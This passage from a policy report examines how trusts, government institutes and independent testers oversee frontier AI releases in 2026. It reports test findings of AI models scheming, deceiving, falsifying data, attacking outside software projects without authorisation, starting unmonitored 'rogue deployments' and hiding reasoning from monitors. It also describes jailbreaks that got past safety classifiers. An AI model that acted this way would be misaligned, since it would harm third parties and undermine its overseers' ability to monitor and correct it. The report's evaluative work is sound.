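Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes by elimination that the trust must have appointed him. The other three directors are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

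The trust has been slow to use its rights. In 2024 Anthropic expected the trust to be entitled to three of the five board seats by that November. The company only announced that the trust's appointees formed a majority on 14 April 2026, still within the four years it had promised in 2023. That majority lasted about five weeks, until Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, so for those five months the trust had chosen three of the six directors.

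An even split favoured management because, according to loops, the charter in force in early October let the chief executive break a tied vote as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trust could have prevented this at any time by filling the vacant seat.

### How long an objection would take to stop a release

If the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to release a model they consider dangerous, and its managers will not listen to them, the trust's formal route to intervening has several steps.

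The trustees must first agree among themselves. If the trust's three directors refuse to intervene, the trust can remove them. This step could be quick because the trust holds the only Class T share and does not have to campaign for votes. However, it would need replacements ready on the same day. Otherwise, until it found new directors, the board would consist of the two Amodeis and Razavi, none of whom it chose.

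The new directors would then have to order the chief executive to hold the release, or dismiss him. On a full board, all four would have to agree to outvote the other three. If they dismissed him, they would have to find a successor who would hold the release, and they would risk a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's directors in November 2023.

The trust does not fully control one of the four seats, that of the "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct, and send the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own authority, one short of a majority.

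Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the nominating committee, which can contest the trust's fourth director. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally expects such committees to be independent of management but exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust elects most of the board. The trust's power to elect directors has therefore allowed Amodei to serve on the committee.

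All this might take a few weeks if the trustees had four willing candidates waiting and the new board acted at its first meeting. Several months is more likely, given how long Kreps's seat stayed empty. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after GPT-6.1, so a model and its successor could both be on sale before the trust's objection had any formal effect.

The informal route is much faster. According to Kahn, trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly those that involve the risks of AI. They could also call Liddell or Narasimhan, who made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. In a dispute over one model, the trust has something like advisory power, backed by the threat of replacing directors. The strength of that threat depends on whether anyone expects the trustees to carry it out, and they have never publicly removed a director.

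Anthropic did not design the trust for disputes of this kind. In 2023 it said that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, and that the trustees would mostly deal with long-range matters. One example was ensuring that the company's leaders had incentives to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that meant not being first to market. The power to appoint directors suits that job fairly well, because a board that has spent two years hiring cautious executives may never need to stop a launch. But if the executives turn out to be less cautious than the directors thought, the trust offers no quick remedy.

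### What the trustees learn, and what they must approve

Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company. Before the share sale, these included handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else and a transfer of most of the company's shares, two examples loops gives from the charter. The notice gives trustees time to act through their directors, but it does not give them a vote on the action.

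Under the agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, trustees may also request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work clearly out of proportion to the benefit. This is a stronger right than many outside reviewers have, but trustees need to know that there is something to ask about. In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic partly addressed this by promising the trust the results of safety evaluations and a quarterly report on how well the company was following the policy.

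The 2026 version leaves ordinary release decisions with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) summarises how Anthropic describes the process to investors. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Managers then decide case by case, and they may delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work.

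The exception is when Anthropic justifies a release largely by the risks from rivals' models. The trust and the board must then both approve the risk report, so the trustees could effectively veto the release under the company's own rules.

This veto has weaknesses. Managers write the report, so they have considerable control over whether the comparison with rivals is a main or supporting argument. Sharma asks who ensures that the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had the same problem. The veto also comes from a company policy, not from the trust's stock, and Anthropic rewrote that policy as recently as February 2026.

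Commentators have described the trust's authority differently. In *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article that appeared four days before Anthropic's IPO filing, Theo Francis wrote that the trust could block important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, supports the narrower reading. It states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", and that its stock "does not otherwise have voting rights" on matters put to stockholders generally. Francis's description fits the approval of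 certain risk reports, but not releases in general.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, looked in the prospectus for a rule that managers must defer to the board over a dangerous model. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen one. The Responsible Scaling Policy does identify who decides. But as Sharma and Frazier describe them, neither document specifies what happens if the chief executive wants to release a model and the directors are uneasy. The board could still use its ordinary power to instruct or dismiss him.

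Directors who wanted to delay a release would also need enough money to get through the delay. Sharma advises boards to work out before approving a launch how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay, so that using a safeguard does not start a financial crisis. Anthropic could survive such a delay, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its existing models would still bring in revenue. But he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, which the company can meet only if its revenue keeps growing quickly. Directors who delayed one model after another would therefore soon meet serious resistance.

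### The argument that the trust is powerless

Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for three years, and sceptics built a strong argument on what it had not disclosed. A trust like this matters only when it acts against people with a lot of money at stake. Anthropic had acknowledged that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. If the threshold was low, or a few friendly investors held most of the votes, stockholders could take away the trustees' powers the first time the trustees did something costly. Stockholders might never need to, because trustees who knew this would avoid provoking them. The sceptics added that Anthropic could easily have published the key percentages, and they took its silence as a sign that the terms were weak.

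Morley and colleagues, who give the designers' side, describe three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could act alone, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment, and it is reasonable to keep a way out. Five trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or eccentric, and somebody should be able to correct them. Jesse Fried, the Harvard professor who criticised OpenAI's structure, wants investors to have roughly this kind of protection.

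Both sides were right about the design, because the same clause protects a company from bad trustees and exposes good trustees to pressure. Which effect is stronger depends on how large a majority the clause requires and who holds the votes. The sceptics' inference from Anthropic's silence was weaker, since companies keep agreements with their investors private for many ordinary reasons.

The October filing answered several of the sceptics' questions. It includes the trust agreement and shows who holds the votes. A company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Holders of the Class A shares on sale to the public have the remaining 49.9%, however many shares there are. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N stock, which normally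 has no vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The trust's share has no expiry date, but *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Class F share lapses once the company holding it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

These terms largely remove the original concern that outside investors would take over the trust. If a vote to change the trust counts the founders' share in the usual way, investors cannot win without the founders. The risk now comes from people closer to management. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic's cover page is consistent with this reading, because it describes a further class of stock, Class E, that gives non-founder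 employees a vote on "certain limited matters".

That combination could be an obstacle or a formality, depending on the dispute. Many Anthropic employees joined because they worry about AI, and they might defend trustees who had found a real danger. Many also own shares, as many of OpenAI's staff did when they sided with Altman. Anthropic's founders would be asking their employees to support them against a few outsiders whom most of the staff have probably never met.

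The filing also shows who can sue if trustees break the rules. According to Sharma, the voting trustees, Anthropic and the holder of the founders' share each have their own right to enforce the agreement. Outside investors can sue only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. Reuters expected the company to be worth $1.5 trillion. If the relevant shares made up only half of that value, investors would need about $75 billion of stock to sue. Few could meet that threshold, which protects trustees from harassment through the courts but also makes it hard for investors to force negligent trustees to do their job.

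Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic if the founders leave, since no other holder would have a comparable vote. But once the founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. Such boards make hostile takeovers harder because an outsider cannot replace most of the directors in one election. Staggered terms could also slow the trust if it relied on elections instead of using its right to remove directors.

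The sceptics' last question was whether people inside Anthropic would obey the trust in a serious conflict, which no filing could settle. Clear legal authority does not guarantee obedience, since OpenAI's directors had it too. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the five trustees, but it is at least as much a gamble on how founders and employees would behave if the trustees overruled them.

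### The decision to withhold Mythos

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint came in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to offer it to the public. It gave selected outside organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. This was therefore a restricted release rather than a complete refusal to release the model.

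Anthropic presented the decision as the company's own. Under the policy then in force, Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer had final authority over such a release. The trustees may well have given advice, since they are supposed to advise on this kind of risk. There is no public record that they pressed for the restriction or changed its terms. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only that month, so the trustees had little time to influence the decision through the directors.

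Managers acted on a danger they recognised themselves, as OpenAI's did when they cancelled GPT-6.1, so the decision does not show how the trust would respond if managers discounted a warning.

The trust also does not appear to have caused later interruptions to Anthropic's models. The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, for example, followed intervention by the US government.

The trust may still have quiet influence through private advice or deterrence. It does not have to file public reports of its own, as loops notes, so outsiders learn about its work mainly when it appoints someone. Like OpenAI's committee, it could safely publish simple counts, in its case the numbers of risk reports it had approved and refused.

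## Government and independent testers of unreleased models

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust mostly read evidence that company staff have gathered. Outside testers use the model themselves before its release, so they can find dangers that the company's own tests missed. These testers include two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private organizations such as METR and Apollo Research. None of them can forbid a release. They test under agreements with developers, who decide which version to hand over, how long testers get and whether to act on the results.

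### The two government institutes

The British government launched the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its evaluations since then in areas that matter to national security and public safety. It is not a regulator, and companies give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. Its staff design their own tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards. The institute publishes some findings and gives others to developers for their system cards. If it thinks a model is unsafe, it can tell the company, and it can tell the public as much as its confidentiality agreements allow.

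CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI entered their agreements on 5 May 2026.

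The agreements let the government evaluate models before their public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives their purpose as "pre-deployment evaluations and other research", which does not include approving releases. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the renegotiated versions memoranda of understanding (MOUs). Such documents usually record what two parties intend to do and seldom create legally enforceable duties.

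Anthropic offered more at the end of June, after the government had restricted two of its models and CAISI had tested the repaired safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promised designated government partners earlier access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, computing power for tests and help from its technical staff. It also promised to notify officials of any serious way around the safeguards and let them test the repair. These commitments would let testers see more, but Anthropic did not promise to wait for their agreement.

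CAISI can still have more influence than its agreements suggest, because other government officials have stronger powers. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). A company that ignores CAISI may therefore have to deal with the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI. The British institute has no comparable backing against American developers.

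### METR and Apollo Research

METR is a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether companies could keep them under control. It began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. Its access then seems to have lapsed. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found no sign of special access after those two tests, though many people in AI safety had assumed that METR saw new models routinely.

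By 2026 METR had regained and extended this access. Its *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, which cover the company's models and practices more broadly.

Testers' right to publish has varied by project. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR disclosed at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. The report concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement. OpenAI had little reason to object to that conclusion, so the case does not show how its lawyers would have treated an alarming one.

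METR obtained better terms for a study of models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tested their most capable internal models, read the models' chains of thought and gave each company a private report. According to METR's own summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public version.

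METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as sets of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR did not think the agents could keep such a deployment running against a serious effort to shut it down, but it expected this to become easier for them within months. The study is good evidence that a private tester can publish criticism of companies it depends on. However, it covered a period rather than a launch, so the companies did not have to decide whether to delay a release because of its findings.

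Apollo Research specialises in testing models for deception, such as hiding facts from users or sabotaging work they have agreed to do. In 2025 it gave unusually direct advice against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, either inside or outside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Apollo had no power to enforce this advice. Anthropic continued training the model and released a later version in May 2025. It is unclear whether the advice delayed the release, since developers do not normally release such early versions anyway.

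### GPT-5.5 and a repair that outsiders could not check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, although outsiders had not been able to confirm that a problem they had found was fixed. The UK institute judged it the most capable model yet on individual cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI wanted to sell it to the general public and rely on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests, while giving vetted users more help. The strength of those safeguards therefore mattered more than if only a few partners had access to the model.

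The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets around the safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the fix. The final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak in those testers' campaigns. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the release went ahead even though the institute could not properly test that configuration itself.

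OpenAI accepted the original warning and worked on the flaw, but whether the fix worked was unresolved. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepts that it may have worked and that OpenAI had other protections, including monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts. He objects that the public had only the company's word for it, and that the company had no obligation to listen to any of its testers.

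A modest power to delay would have suited this case well. The institute had found the flaw within a working day, so a second attempt, on the final version, need not have delayed the launch for long. If the institute had failed to break the new safeguards, that would have been much better evidence that they were sound than OpenAI's assurance, though not proof. SecureBio retested a repair in this way before GPT-6.2 Astra launched.

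### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already delayed GPT-6 Astra when outside testers' results appeared. In early August the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, a delay it put at several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the finding came from internal evaluations and that a White House official confirmed the company had reported the delay voluntarily. The delay was a substantial use of OpenAI's own safety framework, and no outside body had ordered it.

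Several outside groups tested Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports their main results.

| Tester | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorised attacks during simulated cybersecurity tests | Attacks in 60 of 499 runs, falling to 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Abilities that could help the model evade monitoring | Large increases over GPT-5.6 Sol, with tests on agent tasks left unfinished |
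| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, with frequent signs that the model knew it was in a test |
| Irregular, a security company | Ability to attack computer systems | 86 of 226 challenges solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no success against fully hardened targets |
| SecureBio | Refusal of dangerous biology requests | 82.9% refused, against 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
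| Four private firms | Ways round the safeguards | None that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

The UK institute built its attack test after AI models had tampered with real software projects that other programs depend on. It gave Astra a hard cybersecurity problem in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for a project outside the exercise and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. Astra usually considered what the exercise allowed before acting and often tried to ask the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

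This result complicates OpenAI's most encouraging one. In the company's own test, Astra never attacked the decoy systems around a difficult task, but in the institute's test, it attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions did not mention the internet. Both results can be correct because the tests tempted the model in different ways. That difference is a good reason to let outsiders design their own tests. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would naturally test for a repeat of it, while the institute looked for a related failure in a different setting.

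The strongest reason to discount the finding is that Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of danger. The institute acknowledged this but pointed to earlier incidents in which other companies' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated and then exceeded their limits. It was still running follow-up experiments on this question when it supplied its findings for the card.

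Time more obviously constrained the institute's work on monitoring. Reading a model's chain of thought helps only if the model needs to write its reasoning down. The institute therefore gave Astra mathematics problems and made it answer immediately. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra could do far more reasoning that no monitor would see. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. After the release, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different method and reached a broadly similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

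Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. It followed instructions about content or style in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor. These abilities could help a model evade monitors, but the institute was careful not to claim that Astra does so. It did not complete the tests that would have come closest to answering that question, in which the model was given long tasks with tools. It also noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

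Apollo had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's chain of thought. On one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, however, about half of Astra's samples contained remarks showing awareness of being evaluated. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

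That judgement bears directly on OpenAI's case for releasing Astra, which was that the model respected safety restrictions in alignment tests more often than its predecessor, so the company could be confident despite weaker monitoring. If Astra behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, those results cannot fully make up for the weaker monitoring. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique posted on LessWrong, goes further and treats some of the behaviour that OpenAI presented as better alignment as a warning sign. OpenAI did check for the effect of test recognition by excluding cases where either model voiced suspicion of a test, and Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work. The check is useful, but it cannot catch suspicion that a model does not write down, and Astra had become better at thinking without writing.

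To its credit, OpenAI published these criticisms in its own safety report. In describing the institute's and Apollo's tests, the company does not mention changing the model in response or delaying the launch to let the institute finish. It did add a system that monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour while customers use it, and credits the design to its internal experience with the model. OpenAI therefore moved the launch date because of internal tests, but apparently did not move it again when outside testers needed more time.

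In the public records of these cases, no outside tester's finding by itself postponed an announced release. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because developers seldom announce a date far in advance and can repair many faults within the existing schedule, as OpenAI did with the one SecureBio found. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest case of a stopped launch, because of its own assessment. Outside testers have made it more likely that somebody sees a warning, but they have had much less effect on whether a company delays a release until the concern is resolved.

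### Evaluators with permanent access

Short visits before a launch caused several of these problems. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry should improve frontier models more slowly. As a first step, he committed his company to replacing such visits with permanent, employee-level access for outside evaluators. Sam Altman agreed and made the same commitment for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work, Rosenbacke and colleagues report.

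An evaluator with a permanent place in the company could follow a model through training and keep access after the launch team finished its work. The evaluator could have tested GPT-5.5's final safeguards, or kept working on Astra after three days. They could also see internal tests. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, an outsider might have asked about the agents' unauthorised traffic sooner than OpenAI did, though the company's engineers had the same access and did not grasp the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July.

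The published work so far looks more like long visits than permanent placements. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and published the results in March, six months before the pledge. METR's list of its work, which runs to 5 November, includes no permanent placement at either company. It is too early to say the promise has been broken, because contracts for such placements take time to negotiate and the companies may choose other evaluators.

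Companies have a reasonable case for going slowly. An evaluator with an employee's access could leak trade secrets or become a target for thieves who want a model's weights. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year, and that attackers had later probed its systems. It believed they had obtained no sensitive information. Tighter security can address this concern, but a company could also cite security to justify withholding the most important evidence.

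Permanent access might be enough without a veto if most warnings get lost rather than overruled. An on-site evaluator can raise a fault months before launch, when it is easier to fix and no manager has publicly committed to a date. Employees may also speak more openly to someone who cannot cancel their project. If the evaluator had a veto, managers could start controlling every document and conversation, and the evaluator would learn less.

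Rosenbacke and colleagues do not think access is enough. Amodei compared his plan to bank supervision, and they reply that he left out the features that make bank supervision work. Banks cannot stop paying a supervisor who displeases them. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance, and can finally take action such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator with only a desk and permission to publish can do none of this. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest writing a power to stop certain actions into the access contract, so that companies could begin before any law required it.

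Their own banking example shows that such powers can go unused. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad authority over Credit Suisse and expressed concern about the bank for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A veto would help little if the evaluator were too cautious to use it. It would matter most when the evaluator is sure of the danger and the managers are determined to launch, which is also when friendly access is least likely to change the managers' minds.

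Amodei does not appear to see access as a final arrangement. In June he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His company could carry out the September commitment without waiting for Congress.

### Cooperation and publicity

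Sceptics doubt that testers who depend on a company's goodwill can stand up to it, however good their access. A tester that embarrasses a developer may get less time with the next model, an older version, or no access at all. This risk can influence testers even if the company never threatens them. They know that losing access would end much of their research, and they can sincerely believe that softening a criticism today protects a more important one next year. METR's experience after mid-2023 shows how easily access can lapse. Money is a smaller worry for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But donors cannot supply an unreleased model, and METR acknowledges that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

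The counterargument is that developers also need credible testers. OpenAI devotes several pages of a system card to outside results because customers and officials trust them more than the company's own. If the next card omitted the UK institute or Apollo, journalists would ask why. Testers can also take their evidence elsewhere. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face incident. Testers have also published findings that were awkward for developers without an obvious penalty. The institute made it known that it had not verified GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI still gave it access to Astra a few months later. METR still worked inside OpenAI in October after its report on rogue deployments.

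These examples count against the sceptics' strongest claim, that testers dare not criticise. They do not rule out a milder effect on what testers study or how firmly they write. Outsiders could hardly detect such an effect, because a report with a toned-down conclusion would look much like an honest, moderate one.

Publicity also tends to come too late to influence a release, because outside test results usually reach the public in the system card on launch day, or later. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. A bad review at that point can hurt a company's reputation and make it more careful with its next model, but people are already using the current one. Testers could gain some influence over the current release if developers agreed in advance to let them publish a short statement before launch, saying how long they had to test, whether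 they had tested the final version, and which findings remained open. The developer could still release the model, but any objection would already be public.

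## The US government's interventions in model releases in 2026

The clearest case of outsiders halting a frontier model came in June 2026. An order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide, three days after their launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted a launch at the government's request. Congress had passed no law on when the government may stop a release, so officials relied on export controls in the first case and persuasion in the second.

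### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. The US and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

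Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off what *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls a 24-hour scramble. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

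At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order let American users keep their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's older models stayed available.

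On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations or to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted even though it had the stronger safeguards, presumably because anyone could sign up for it. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

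### The repair and CAISI's opinion of it

Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but the public knows of this opinion only through Anthropic. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments for the time being. If Anthropic's summary is fair, the opinion counts against the shutdown, because the government's own specialists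 thought highly of safeguards that the Commerce Department had treated as inadequate.

### Whether the order corrected a discounted warning

The events appear to fit the definition of a corrected warning. Amazon supplied evidence of danger, Anthropic judged the danger too minor to justify withdrawing Fable 5, and the government acted on the evidence and forced a change. Whether the correction was useful depends on how dangerous the flaw was.

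Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting the single flaw. An attacker without access to Fable 5 could therefore have obtained the same help from other models.

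Anthropic also explained why someone could get past its classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. As a safety margin, it had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and a minor jailbreak, unlike a universal one, might unlock only those requests. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, quotes an outside security researcher who read the findings and thought Amazon's staff had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

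The government has explained much less. Lutnick gave no reason in his first letter. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, another part of the department, according to S&P Global (2026).

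Anthropic was judging its own product, and its comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report. An official who read that report on 12 June could reasonably have feared that a method that worked on mild requests would soon work on worse ones. Anthropic itself had withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public in April because of its hacking abilities. But neither Sacks's account nor Kessler's testimony includes an example of something the technique got Fable 5 to do that weaker models could not. The most likely explanation is that Amazon found a real but minor gap in the classifiers and the government overreacted.

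This case succeeds at every step in the four-step model of a corrected warning. Officials saw the warning, took it seriously and acted, and nobody overrode them. Their decision was still probably wrong, or at least disproportionate. The order took a commercial product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, and took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A narrower order could have given Anthropic a week or two to block the technique while Fable 5 stayed online, and would have led to the same repair.

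The earlier government reviews of Fable 5 made little difference. Either the American and British testers missed the technique, or they saw something like it and did not think it serious. The testers had no authority to clear the model, so CEPA overstates their role when it says the government had cleared it before launch. Still, a company that submits to a review might expect the findings to affect how the government responds to a complaint three days later.

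### The legal basis and the challenge to it

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The department can impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their use for AI models, and for access to those models, unprecedented. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but the law does not require their approval for an is-informed letter. Kessler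 confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why Lutnick's choice of legal provisions was odd. He cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but his order applied to foreigners from every country and he did not identify a military-intelligence use. He also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

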